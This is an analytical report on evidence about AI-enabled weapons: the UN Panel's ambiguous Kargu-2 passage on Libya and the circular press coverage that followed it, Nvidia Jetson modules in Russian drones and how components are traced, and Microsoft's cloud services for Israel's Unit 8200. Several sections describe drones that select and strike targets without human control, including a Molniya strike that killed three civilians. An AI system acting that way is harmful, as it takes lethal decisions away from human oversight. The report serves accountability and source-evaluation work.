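STM, a Turkish state-owned arms company, makes the Kargu-2, a four-rotor armed drone that one person can carry. It is a loitering munition, which circles over an area and then dives into a target and explodes. In 2021, news outlets around the world reported that Kargu-2 drones might have attacked soldiers in Libya without a human operator, which would probably have been the first known attack of its kind. The stories relied on two paragraphs in a report to the UN Security Council.

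The report concerned Libya's civil war. In April 2019, forces loyal to Khalifa Haftar, a commander based in the east, attacked Tripoli, the capital and seat of the UN-recognised Government of National Accord. Turkey armed the government and the United Arab Emirates armed Haftar, both in breach of an arms embargo that the Security Council had imposed in 2011. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya, a group of independent experts, investigates breaches of the embargo. Its 548-page *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021) is dated 8 March 2021.

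The press coverage conflated three claims that need different evidence: that Kargu-2s were in Libya, that Turkey broke the embargo by supplying them, and that they attacked people with no human in control.

### What the Panel wrote

The Kargu-2 appears in paragraph 63, in an account of how Turkish equipment changed the course of the war. After describing an offensive that the government announced on 27 March 2020, the Panel states that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", along with similar weapons, "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops. It says the autonomous systems were "programmed" to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition", which it calls a "fire, forget and find" capability.

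The "or" makes it unclear which weapons did the hunting. But in paragraph 64, the Panel writes that retreating troops faced "continual harassment" from both armed drones and lethal autonomous weapons systems, so it did mean that loitering munitions took part in attacks. That sentence doesn't name the Kargu-2, though, and the Panel's list of weapons that reached the government's forces also includes the Israeli-made Harpy, another loitering munition.

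The wording about autonomy is also ambiguous. "Remotely engaged" could mean that a person controlled the weapon from a distance, or just that the attack came from far away. A drone that doesn't require a data link can still be flown with one, so the sentence about programming is clearer about what the weapons could do than about what they did. The Panel seems to use "lethal autonomous weapons systems" as a label for a class of weapon. In its table of embargo violations and in the title of the annex on the Kargu-2, it calls the drone simply a "loitering munition".

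The Panel gives no date or place for any Kargu-2 attack, no number of drones and no victims. The phrase "significant casualties" in paragraph 64 refers to Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems. By contrast, when the Panel investigated an attack on the town of Qasr Bin Ghashir on 3 June 2020, it gave the approximate hour and counted 17 civilians dead and 16 injured, but it did not name the weapon, because its images were not sharp enough.

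The sourcing is just as thin. A footnote to the heading of that part of the report lists confidential military sources, reporting by the UN mission in Libya, two publications by outside analysts, the Panel's own analysis and social media commentary. The Panel doesn't connect any of these to the sentence about programming, which could have come from an informant who watched crews set up the drones or from someone who had read a product description. The only evidence the Panel cites specifically for the Kargu-2 is annex 30, a one-page infographic that can identify the weapon but can't show how anyone used it.

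### Presence and supply

The evidence that Kargu-2s were in Libya is fairly good. The Panel says it identified the transfer on 27 May 2020, and Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* mentions that remnants found there came from a Kargu-2. Wreckage is strong evidence that a drone was there because investigators can compare the parts with the maker's pictures.

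Wreckage is weaker evidence of who sent a weapon than of what the weapon is. MILMAG's *Polish Warmate found in Libya* describes photographs on social media of a dismantled Warmate, a Polish loitering munition. The manufacturer, WB Group, confirmed the type, but nobody knew which country had been operating it. The Panel cautioned that it did not hold the country of manufacture responsible for a transfer unless it said so. It named no responsible state for an Iranian-made anti-tank missile, but it named Turkey for the Kargu-2.

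The Panel's evidence for some other Turkish shipments was much more detailed. Three crew members of the cargo ship *Bana* described in writing how they loaded military vehicles in the Turkish port of Mersin and unloaded them in Tripoli in January 2020. The Panel also had the crew's photographs of howitzers and anti-aircraft guns on board, and a fuel receipt from Tripoli's port. For the Kargu-2 it published only the infographic, so the finding against Turkey depends partly on the wider pattern, which is strong. Turkey had signed a military cooperation agreement with the Tripoli government in November 2019, and the Panel attributed more than a dozen other transfers to it over the following year.

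If Turkey supplied the drones, it breached the UN arms embargo whether or not anyone used them autonomously, because the embargo covers arms of all types. The Tripoli government's consent would not have changed that. Some states had sent military equipment with its approval, saying it was for fighting terrorism, and the Panel held that the embargo took precedence.

According to Global Sanctions' *UN Panel of Experts presents annual Libya sanctions report* (2026), the Panel again found Turkey in breach, along with Belarus, Egypt, Italy and Pakistan, in its report on October 2024 to February 2026. This makes the earlier finding about Turkey a little more credible, but it concerns a different period and doesn't show how anyone flew a Kargu-2 in 2020.

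Under the Admiralty code, the Panel should get a B, for a usually reliable source. The drones' presence and Turkey's role each seem to merit a 2, "probably true". The claim that the drones attacked people autonomously should get a 6, because there is nothing independent to compare it with.

### How the passage became a first killing

Early coverage of the Panel's findings focused on the arms embargo rather than the drone. UN News' *Libya arms embargo 'totally ineffective'* (2021) led with the embargo's failure and the abuse of civilians and migrants. In April, the research organisation Security Council Report (2021) also stressed the embargo, and judged that Turkey's support had turned the war in the government's favour.

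Interest in the Kargu-2 grew in late May, and the early coverage included caveats. Zachary Kallenborn, an American analyst, wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that if an autonomous attack had killed anyone, it would probably be the first known case. KPBS (2021), a public broadcaster in San Diego, quoted him on 1 June and noted that the Panel had not explicitly said that anyone died. The New York Times' *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters* (2021) also noted this. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) said the incident would be a first "if confirmed".

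Other outlets left out the "if". Live Science wrote that, according to the UN report, a drone "may have killed people for the first time", without consulting a human beforehand. Middle East Eye's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* credited the same idea to UN experts in its headline. On 8 June 2021, Syriac Press' *Turkey likely used lethal autonomous weapons systems in Libya* reported that, according to the Panel, Turkey had probably used the Kargu-2 against people "for the first time". The Panel's passage doesn't mention deaths or a "first time", or specify whether Turkish or Libyan crews launched the drones.

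Al-Monitor and Middle East Eye also changed the date, placing the drone's use in March 2020. The Panel mentioned March only as the month when the government announced its offensive, and put the pursuit of retreating troops after that. A March attack would have had to happen in the last five days of the month. April or May is more likely, because the government retook the western coast in April and pushed Haftar's forces away from Tripoli by early June.

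Some of the coverage was copied. The Independent reported that the Panel had "not delved into details" on whether anyone died, and the Armenian site 1lurer.am (2021) carried the same sentence word for word. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, groups The New York Times' story with other reports under a single incident. That is a sensible way to count them, although the incident's title calls the drone both "autonomous" and "remotely used".

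This is circular reporting, and because its origin is visible, a reader can work out how much evidence the repetition adds. Suppose the reader starts with a 30% probability that somebody used a loitering munition autonomously in Libya. Suppose also that the Panel would have written its passage 60% of the time if that had happened, and 30% of the time if the drones merely had an autonomous mode. The likelihood ratio is 2, which raises the probability to 46%. The eight news stories described above add nothing because they all rely on the Panel. A reader who treated each of them as an independent source of the same strength would reach a probability above 99%.

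The claim persists in academic writing. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls Libya one of the "first documented cases" of autonomous weapons making targeting decisions without direct human control, and places the attack in 2021, the year of the Panel's report. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) more cautiously describes the Kargu-2 as "deployed on battlefields in Libya" and notes that governments and manufacturers are often vague about whether anyone has used autonomous modes in operations.

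### STM's denial and the case on each side

STM denied that the drone had attacked targets autonomously in Libya, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. The headline suggests a broader denial, that the Kargu-2 cannot strike autonomously at all. That broader claim would be hard to reconcile with how the company has presented the drone. Descriptions based on STM's material mention autonomous and manual modes and machine-learning software for attacking still or moving targets, and STM's chief executive has claimed that the Kargu has facial recognition.

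Neither the advertising nor the denial is strong evidence. STM has a reason to exaggerate what its drones can do when selling them, and to play it down when facing headlines about killer robots. It would also know little about any particular attack unless its staff were present or the users had shared their records. As reported, the denial concerned autonomous use, not whether Kargu-2s were in Libya, so it does little to weaken the evidence that they were there.

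Kallenborn had reasonable grounds for taking the possibility of autonomous use seriously. KPBS and others describe a drone that can fly autonomously or under an operator's control, and the Panel had confidential military sources whom outsiders could not interview. If one of those sources had seen crews launch drones with no data link, the report's sentence about programming would be a fair summary. Six specialists also signed the report, and their rules barred them from treating uncorroborated social media posts as evidence.

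The argument that the passage is too thin as evidence of an autonomous attack starts from its purpose. The Panel was investigating arms transfers, and it had to identify the weapon and its supplier, which it could do without knowing who or what selected the targets. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an analysis that the International Committee of the Red Cross reprinted, describes the report as an "extremely thorough account of an extremely complex conflict", of which only one paragraph matters here. Thorough investigators who believed they had found the first autonomous attack on people would probably have given it more than a few sentences and a footnote shared with the rest of the section. This is the stronger argument, but it mainly weakens the evidence for an autonomous attack, which may still have happened without anyone documenting it.

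### Why the mode is hard to establish

A loitering munition with target-recognition software can work in several ways. An operator can steer it into a target by hand, or select a target on a screen and let the software follow it, so that the drone still hits if the radio link fails. The drone can also search an area and attack whatever its software classifies as a target, with no person approving that strike. The public debate was about this last possibility. The Panel's remark about data connectivity would fit a target that an operator had already selected, but the word "find" suggests a drone that searched for its own.

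All of these attacks can leave the same wreckage, with identical motors, camera, processor and explosive. A recovered airframe is therefore excellent evidence of the drone's type, but its likelihood ratio on the question of autonomy is close to 1. Survivors can't help much either, because someone on the ground who sees a drone dive can't tell whether a person several kilometres away picked the target.

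Radio recordings would be more useful, but not conclusive. If there was no signal between the drone and its operator, the drone was flying on its own at that moment, but the operator might already have chosen the target. If there was a signal, it might have carried only video and no instructions. Jamming could give a crew a reason to use an autonomous mode, because it cuts the link, but the jamming the Panel describes in these paragraphs came from a Turkish system and was directed at Haftar's side.

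The best evidence would be the drone's software settings and logs, which could show its operating mode, the time of the last command and whether a person confirmed the target. The drone's memory may not survive, since the weapon destroys itself when it attacks, but the ground control unit stays with the crew and could hold a copy of the same information. An investigator would have to check that nobody had altered the records, and compare them with the crew's testimony and the drone's software version.

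The people most likely to have that evidence are the crews, their commanders and perhaps STM. STM is not on the Panel's list of companies it wrote to. The Panel sent 19 letters to the Turkish government between October 2019 and early 2021 and received seven replies. The list doesn't show what each letter was about, so it is unclear whether the Panel asked Turkey how the drones had selected their targets.

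## Nvidia modules in Russian drones: what recovered wreckage shows

The UN investigators in Libya published one page of images of the Kargu-2. In Ukraine, soldiers and investigators have taken apart hundreds of Russian weapons, some of which contained a Jetson, a small computer that Nvidia sells for robots, cameras and other machines that process images on the spot. The current Orin generation starts at $249, compared with about $30,000 for an H100.

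| Weapon | Public since | Module | Who published the find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lancet, a loitering munition | March 2023 | Jetson TX2 | A Ukrainian activist |
| V2U, a loitering munition | June 2025 | Jetson Orin | Ukrainian military intelligence |
| Geran-2 (series MS001), the Russian version of Iran's Shahed-136 | June 2025 | Jetson Orin | A Ukrainian radio specialist, then military intelligence |
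| Klin, a loitering munition | 2026 | Jetson TX2 | Ukrainian military intelligence |
| Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone | 2026 | Jetson Orin | Ukrainian officials, then The New York Times |
| S-71M Monokhrom, a cruise missile | August 2026 | Jetson Orin | Ukrainian military intelligence |

### Who found what

The activist Pavlo Kashchuk posted photographs of the inside of a captured Lancet on Facebook, according to Sundries' *Russian kamikaze drone “Lancet” equipped with NVIDIA Jetson TX2 computer*. They showed a Jetson TX2 module, but many of the other parts had no labels. Faragasso, of the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, later listed the same module in *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts*. He worked from published images and articles, without handling a drone himself. His references for the Jetson are news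 stories from 19 and 20 March 2023 that seem to describe Kashchuk's teardown, so his list does not document a second find.

Most later finds come from Ukraine's military intelligence service, HUR, which runs a public portal called War & Sanctions, as DW notes. By August 2026, HUR specialists had identified 5,816 foreign components in 202 Russian weapons systems, according to ArmyInform's *Foreign Technology Is Killing Ukrainians* (2026). The portal's Geran-2 entry, *Shahed-136 (GERAN-2) MS001* (2025), has a photograph and the product name, "Jetson Orin Nano Developer Kit". The text doesn't include a serial number, production date, supply route or the place where the drone came down. HUR invites readers to send in information about the part's origin.

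UAS Vision's *Russia’s New AI Shahed‑136 Drone Uses NVIDIA Jetson Orin AI Processor* reports that the radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov, known as "Flash", published photographs of an upgraded Shahed's wreckage eight days before that entry. HUR then gave its analysis of the MS001 to a Ukrainian outlet. Litnarovych's *Russia Deploys Upgraded Shahed Drones With Nvidia AI and Western Tech* printed the list of 97 foreign components. The list adds up correctly, but HUR could not trace the markings on three of the components to any country, so calling those three "foreign" is a guess.

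In 2026, HUR reported Nvidia modules in more types of Russian weapons. It found the older TX2 in the Klin, a drone made by the Russian company Roboavia, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI-enabled “Klin” drone runs on US-made Nvidia modules*. In August, it reported an Orin module from the S-71M cruise missile, along with 34 other electronic components.

Accounts of the same module sometimes differ. Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* cites HUR as saying the Jetson was inside a Leetop A203, a Chinese minicomputer, while Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* puts it on a Leetop A603. Such slips are minor in a news story, but they matter for tracing the part, because an investigator would ask Leetop who bought one specific model.

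### How investigators trace a component

Conflict Armament Research (CAR), a British organisation that documents weapons in war zones, has the most systematic method. Its teams have examined well over 12,000 components from Russian, Iranian and North Korean weapons since February 2022, according to *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (Hayes, 2025), a report CAR co-wrote for the International Institute for Strategic Studies.

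Investigators start by photographing the wrecked weapon and its parts, recording the date and location, and interviewing the forces holding it. They then copy the markings on the parts into a database. A part number identifies the product, a date code gives the week or month of manufacture, and a serial or batch number, if the part has one, identifies the individual unit or production run.

CAR then writes to the company whose name is on the part. The company can confirm whether the part is genuine, and manufacturers have told CAR that some were counterfeit. It can also look up the batch in its sales records and name the distributor that received it. CAR then asks the distributor who its customer was, and repeats the process with each buyer until it reaches the last known custodian, meaning the last holder on record.

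CAR traced two components from North Korean ballistic missiles that had landed in Ukraine. Their European manufacturer had legally sold them to a distributor in Hong Kong. It produced one consignment in November 2017 and dispatched it that December, and produced another in March 2021 and dispatched it that April. CAR then followed records through a logistics provider to three wholesalers in China, one of which had taken part in trade shows on the North Korean border since at least 2009. CAR knows which wholesalers ordered the parts and which factory probably built the missiles, but has no documents showing how the parts got from one to the other.

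Traces usually stop around this point. CAR sent more than 1,500 requests to manufacturers between February 2022 and April 2025, and found that parts typically leave the lawful supply chain at the distributors or beyond. Many manufacturers sell cheap components by the million, without serial numbers and through several distributors, and can't see who buys them afterwards. Companies can also choose not to answer. When RUSI, a British defence think tank, worked with Reuters and the Russian outlet iStories to trace parts in Russia's Orlan drone, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre asked the named companies to respond. *Hundreds of Western components found in Russian Orlan drones used against Ukraine* reports that nine of the 17 did.

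Nobody appears to have published a complete trace for a Jetson from a Russian drone, whereas reporters could look up the serial numbers of the server racks in Shanghai in a warranty database. The closest thing to a named route is in UNN's *Chessmen are being assembled*, which cites media reports that a Russian company called IDS Solution had bought Nvidia products through Mvizion, an Uzbek intermediary. Ukraine has sanctioned IDS Solution as one of several firms with ties to the Lancet's manufacturer. The US Commerce Department sanctioned Mvizion in November 2023, at the same time as the drone maker ZALA Aero, according to Kun.uz's *US Department of Commerce imposes sanctions against Mvizion company from Uzbekistan* (2023). These reports describe a route for some Nvidia goods, but nobody has matched a module from a wreck to a purchase on it. HUR has named three suppliers of V2U parts, one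 Russian and two Chinese, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia’s AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone*, but it is unclear whether any of them handled the Jetson.

### When somebody made it, and who sold it

A component's date of manufacture can show that it did not come from stock Russia bought before the war. CAR found a voltage converter made in the second week of January 2023 in a Shahed that came down on 22 April, about 100 days later.

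Nvidia's release dates can help show when a module reached Russia, even if the module has no readable date. Nvidia has shipped the Orin NX only since 2023, so any Orin NX in a Russian drone reached its user after the full-scale invasion of February 2022 and the sanctions that followed. The TX2 came out in 2017, so the TX2 modules in the Lancet and the Klin could be stock from before the invasion.

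The chip in the S-71M is marked TE980M-A1, which resembles an Orin NX marking. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson chip found in Russian cruise missile, Ukraine claims* uses the other markings to date its packaging to March 2025. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile* dates the same chip to October 2025. At least one of these dates is wrong, and only Nvidia or its packaging contractor could confirm the correct one. Either way, the chip was less than a year and a half old when HUR showed it publicly.

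A recent date doesn't show that Nvidia sold anything to Russia. CAR found no evidence that any of the manufacturers it traced had exported missile or drone parts directly to Russia since the invasion, or had known of a military use before the sale. It also found no evidence in these cases that the Chinese or Hong Kong authorities had known of the transactions. The UN Panel could hold Turkey responsible for the Kargu-2 partly because Turkey was openly arming one side. When an electronic module is on retail sale in dozens of countries, finding one in a drone doesn't show that a government was responsible.

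Nvidia's reply has changed slightly. In 2025 a spokesperson said that Jetson modules were consumer-grade products for students, developers and startups, were "not available in Russia", and that Nvidia would cut off any distributor violating US export controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*. In August 2026 the company added that resellers offer second-hand Jetsons and that it "cannot track products after they are sold". It now promised "appropriate action" against customers instead of cutting off distributors.

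The reply is plausible in general because it fits what CAR found for other manufacturers, but the second-hand explanation is less convincing for the S-71M, because a chip that new had little time to be used and resold. Washington's limits on advanced AI chips don't cover the Jetson, but a seller still isn't free to send one to Russia. Hayes explains that even the lowest category of American goods needs a licence if it is going to an embargoed country, a buyer of concern or a prohibited use. Nvidia could check its part of the story by asking HUR for the serial numbers and looking up the distributors.

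### Whether the AI worked

The presence of a Jetson shows that the designers wanted more computing power than a simple flight controller offers. They may have wanted it to recognise targets, compare the ground with stored maps, stabilise video or track a target chosen by an operator. HUR wrote only that the component in the S-71M "may indicate" the use of AI, according to ArmyInform's *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia’s New Monokhrom Missile* (2026). The same missile contains parts of a seeker that homes in on air-defence radars. For the Geran-2, Litnarovych reports that the Jetson "is believed to" enable target recognition, and that its use for evading air defences is unconfirmed.

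Other parts of a drone can be evidence of a human operator. Beskrestnov's Shahed had a radio modem that let a crew steer it from up to 150 km away, and the V2U has a two-way mobile-data link.

The Lancet shows that a drone's hardware can be a poor guide to what the drone can do. Kashchuk's photographs date from March 2023, but the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* places Russia's first use of machine vision, in the Lancet-3, in mid to late 2023. In June 2025 the institute judged that drones with machine vision still could not tell targets apart on their own and could only keep flying at a target after losing the operator's signal.

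The evidence is stronger for the Molniya. On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. The New York Times concluded that one of the drones had chosen its final target without a human pilot, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) explains why. The drones had a camera but no antenna for communicating with an operator. The drone that killed the civilians flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Its Jetson was unencrypted, so Ukrainian experts could read the terrain images and code stored on it. They said the code listed the kinds of objects the drone had been trained to attack.

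Evidence like this was missing in Libya. Without an antenna, no operator could have been steering the drone at the end, and a list of object types is hard to explain if someone had already locked it onto one object. A person had still chosen the petrol station, and the software was meant to pick an object there, such as a propane tank.

Two things limit the finding. First, Tom's Hardware reports that the drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, so it never reached the object it is supposed to have chosen. The deaths are good evidence that nobody was steering, but not that the recognition software worked or failed. Second, the analysis of the code comes from Ukrainian officials and experts. Reporters photographed Jetsons in two other drones that had survived largely intact, and Nvidia confirmed the model, but the newspaper's article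 does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians. If Ukraine gave an outside laboratory a copy of the software, engineers could run it on test images to see what it selects.

Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called it the first documented case of civilian deaths caused by a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. The words "civilian" and "Russian" matter because Ukrainian quadcopters reportedly killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024.

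### When the main source is fighting the war

HUR has an interest in these finds because Ukraine wants its allies to tighten export controls. In August 2026, HUR showed the S-71M's Jetson to Ukrainian diplomats alongside dozens of other foreign parts. Because anyone can buy a Jetson, a photo of one next to a wreck doesn't prove it came from the drone. Beskrestnov isn't a neutral second source either, since he advises Ukraine's defence minister, according to TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian Molniya drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin*.

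Selective evidence is a more likely problem than forged evidence. War & Sanctions lists foreign components and leaves out those made in Russia. CAR records every component it can identify, and found that a third of those in Russian missiles were made in Russia, but only about 7% of those in Russian drones. The drones therefore depend on foreign parts considerably more than the missiles do, which a list of foreign parts can't show.

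Hunterbrook's *How Western Tech Powers Russia's War Against Ukrainian Civilians* describes one of several helpful outside checks. NAKO, a Ukrainian anti-corruption group, independently confirmed 227 of the 228 components that military sources had identified from a Russian Su-34 aircraft. If those sources had misidentified 2% of components, a check of 228 would find one error or none only about 6% of the time. The result suggests that the sources read labels competently, but it is weaker evidence about custody, because a genuine, correctly identified chip could still have come from somewhere else.

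According to *Component commonalities in advanced Russian weapon systems* (2022), Conflict Armament Research (CAR) uses social-media pictures only as background, because their provenance is hard to verify and they often don't show the markings needed for a trace. Its investigators examine the parts themselves, but they usually do so after Ukrainian forces have recovered them, and they see only some of them. CAR therefore depends on Ukraine for the first link in the chain of custody, the record of who has held an item since it was found. Ukraine could strengthen that link by recording the place and time of each recovery and every later handover, and by sealing the parts in between.

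Nvidia's sales records are the check that Ukraine can't influence. If they showed that a batch of modules had gone to a distributor whose customers also supplied Russian firms, it would be very hard to believe that the wreckage was staged. For the Molniya, Nvidia has provided part of this check by confirming the module's model from photographs, which it had no commercial reason to do. Some evidence also comes from Russian industry. Faragasso cites the catalogue of Albatross, a Russian drone maker, which lists an on-board module based on a Jetson.

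Together, these checks leave little doubt that Russian drones contain Jetsons. Under the Admiralty code, I would rate the modules' presence a 2, close to a 1, and the claim about the Molniya's targeting nearer to a 3 until someone outside Ukraine has examined the targeting software.

The Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations, first released in 2020 by the UN human rights office and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, sets standards for using online material as evidence in international investigations. Under the protocol, investigators should save the picture along with its web address, the page's source code, the surrounding text and any metadata, and record who collected it and when. They should also compute a hash, a short string calculated from the file that changes if the file changes. They then have to verify the item by examining its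 source, technical properties and content separately.

The photograph of the Geran-2's Jetson would meet only some of these requirements. Its source and content are clear, but the entry doesn't name the photographer or the place, and a hash taken today could reveal only changes made to the image after today. The protocol covers digital evidence, so it can't make up for a gap in the wreck's custody record. Investigators need to document custody of both the wreck and the photograph.

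### Why these parts are missing from arms-transfer statistics

The best-known public record of the arms trade is the database of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which covers transfers of major conventional weapons since 1950. SIPRI compiles it from open sources such as newspapers, specialist journals and government documents, which often disagree about how many weapons a state ordered, when they arrived or even who supplied them. SIPRI's researchers weigh the sources, estimate where they must, and put uncertain figures in brackets. They list the year and size of an order separately from the years and numbers of deliveries, so a signed contract alone does not count as a delivery. Neither entry records whether soldiers used the weapon, or in which mode.

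SIPRI's database would exclude a Jetson even if its transfer were public. The database includes illegal supplies if the supplier hands the weapons over voluntarily, but the item must be a major weapon or one of a few listed parts, such as certain engines and radars, and must have a military purpose. A commercial computer module meets neither condition. SIPRI also counts unmanned aircraft only if they weigh at least 20 kg loaded, which excludes many battlefield drones, and it has no category for software sold on its own.

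SIPRI's reported value would also be a poor measure of such transfers. It reflects military capability, based on the known production costs of a core set of weapons, rather than the price the buyer paid. There is no agreed way to value a $249 module that lets a cheap drone find a target without a pilot. If SIPRI's figures show no transfer of AI equipment to Russia, a researcher can't tell from them whether one took place.

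## Military use of AI services: Microsoft and Unit 8200, and Chinese army tenders

An army that rents AI services over the internet gives outsiders even less to examine than one that flies a drone with a Jetson inside, because the service leaves no shipping or customs records and no hardware to recover from a wreck. Cloud companies run many customers' programs in the same data centres, so satellite images can't show whether an army is among the customers. The evidence has to come from documents such as contracts and budgets, from insiders, or from the supplier.

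The supplier often has the best records. Cloud companies generally charge by use, for example by the amount of data stored or the hours of speech transcribed, so their billing systems record quantities, dates and locations. The bills don't show what the stored files contain or what soldiers did with the results, and the company may have promised its customers not to look at their files.

### The August 2025 report on Unit 8200

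Unit 8200 is the Israeli army's electronic-intelligence unit, roughly equivalent to the US National Security Agency. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call jointly reported that the unit had moved recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls onto Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the reporters interviewed 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and the Guardian obtained internal Microsoft documents.

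The documents suggest that 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data were on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands by July 2025, with smaller amounts in Ireland and Israel. They also describe daily contact between Microsoft and the unit. The account of what the data contained comes mainly from the interviews. Sources said that the unit's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of suspects, and that Azure let it store the calls of millions of people, with the goal of "a million calls an hour". Three Israeli intelligence sources said that the unit's archive had been a basis for planning lethal air strikes in Gaza.

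The reporters described 11,500 terabytes as equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. The hours are converted from storage size, not counted from recordings, and imply a rate of 128 kilobits per second. That is twice the rate of a standard digital phone line, so the same space would hold 400 million hours at the phone-line rate. Much of the data may not be calls. Dozens of Israeli army units had bought cloud services from Microsoft, and +972 Magazine cautioned that nobody could tell how much of the total belonged to Unit 8200.

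The amount is at least large enough for the archive the sources described. If an average call lasts two minutes, a million calls an hour would produce 800,000 hours of audio a day and fill 200 million hours in about 250 days. Nobody has shown that the unit reached its goal of a million calls an hour.

The 11 sources may be much weaker evidence than 11 independent reports, because some had served in the unit under Yossi Sariel, who championed the project, and may have repeated what he told his staff. One said Sariel "bragged a lot" about his connection with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. But several sources defended the project and said it had saved Israeli lives. People who approve of a surveillance system have little reason to make up the surveillance, so their descriptions of it deserve more weight than its critics' descriptions.

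### Microsoft's first review

Microsoft had already reviewed its work for the Israeli military after earlier news stories and protests by its employees. Microsoft (2025) announced on 15 May that it had conducted an internal review and hired an outside firm, which it did not name. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees, assessed documents, and found no evidence that the military had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to target or harm people in Gaza, or that the Israeli defence ministry had broken the terms of service.

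In the same statement, Microsoft acknowledged that it can't see what customers do with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry does on other companies' clouds. According to Fortune, the company did not answer when asked whether the reviewers had consulted the Israeli military. Interviews with Microsoft's staff might have uncovered mentions of a surveillance archive, but they were unlikely to show how an officer chose a target. The finding of "no evidence" is therefore weak evidence about air strikes. It is not much stronger on surveillance, because the documents that the Guardian later obtained were Microsoft's own, and the reviewers either missed them or did not think they showed a violation.

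The May statement is much better evidence that a military AI transfer took place, because in it Microsoft confirmed that it supplied the ministry with Azure cloud services and AI services, including translation. The dispute was therefore always about how the military used the services.

### The second review and what it confirmed

After the August report, a Microsoft spokesperson said that the company's work with Unit 8200 had been about cybersecurity and that Microsoft had never been aware of the surveillance of civilians or the collection of their calls. On 15 August, Microsoft announced a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling, because the Guardian had raised "additional and precise allegations". The precision mattered because reviewers can check the company's accounts for storage in a named country.

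On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the review had found evidence supporting elements of the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's consumption of Azure storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services (Smith, 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). He said Microsoft had disabled "specified" subscriptions of a unit in the ministry, including particular storage and AI services. He did not name the unit or the products, and Microsoft's other work for the ministry continued.

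The reviewers had used only Microsoft's business records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and had not opened any of the ministry's files. Smith thanked the Guardian for using outside sources with information that Microsoft could not access without breaking its privacy commitments.

The table compares the main claims of the August report with what Microsoft's reviews added. The last column gives a suggested credibility grade under the Admiralty code.

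| Claim | Evidence in the August report | What Microsoft added | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Israeli military stored data on Dutch servers | Leaked documents | Confirmed, without giving an amount | 1 |
| Unit 8200 was storing data there | Leaked documents and interviews | Disabled services for an unnamed unit | 2 |
| The data included millions of Palestinians' calls | Interviews | Did not examine the files | 2 |
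| Officers used the calls to plan air strikes | Three intelligence sources | Found no evidence in May, but could not see targeting decisions | 3 |
| Microsoft's leaders knew about the surveillance | Interviews and documents about a 2021 meeting | Denied it | 3 |

Even the first row's sources are only partly independent, because the Guardian's documents came from inside Microsoft and Covington searched Microsoft's internal documents. If both had found the same memo, the review would show that the memo was genuine but would not provide a second source for its claims. Storage-use figures are better corroboration because a billing system records them automatically, so they don't depend on an employee describing the project correctly.

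Microsoft's decision to disable the services is also evidence about the calls, since companies don't lightly cut off a government customer. But Microsoft was under pressure from protesting employees and from 60 investors who had asked it to review how it monitors customers who misuse its AI. Suppose there was a 60% chance that Microsoft would disable the services if its records indicated mass surveillance, and a 20% chance if they were ambiguous and it just wanted the pressure to stop. The likelihood ratio would then be 3, which would raise a 50% probability of mass surveillance to 75%.

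The evidence about what Microsoft's leaders knew is mixed. According to the leaked documents, Nadella called the partnership "critical" when he met Sariel in late 2021. Microsoft replied that he attended for only ten minutes. +972 Magazine noted that the documents summarising the meeting did not mention Palestinians, and treated this as a sign that the company cared little about their privacy. The omission fits Microsoft's denial equally well, because a summary that left out the project's purpose would not have informed anyone at headquarters of it. One intelligence source said that managers at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary received clearer hints, including that the files were audio.

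### Israel's replies

The Israeli army first said that it worked with companies under "regulated and legally supervised agreements" and in accordance with international law. This general denial of wrongdoing did not dispute any of the details. After publication, the army specifically denied that Microsoft was working or had ever worked with it on storing or processing data.

Microsoft confirmed both the storage and the AI services, which makes that second statement hard to accept as written. The army may have meant that Microsoft's staff never handled the data, which would be compatible with renting space on Azure. Sariel declined to comment.

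Microsoft wrote in its final account of the case, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, that it had also invited the ministry to show privately that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms. The summary mentions no such information from the ministry. An intelligence unit might also refuse to explain a lawful archive, so the ministry's silence is little evidence of a violation.

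### A complaint in Ireland and a departure in Israel

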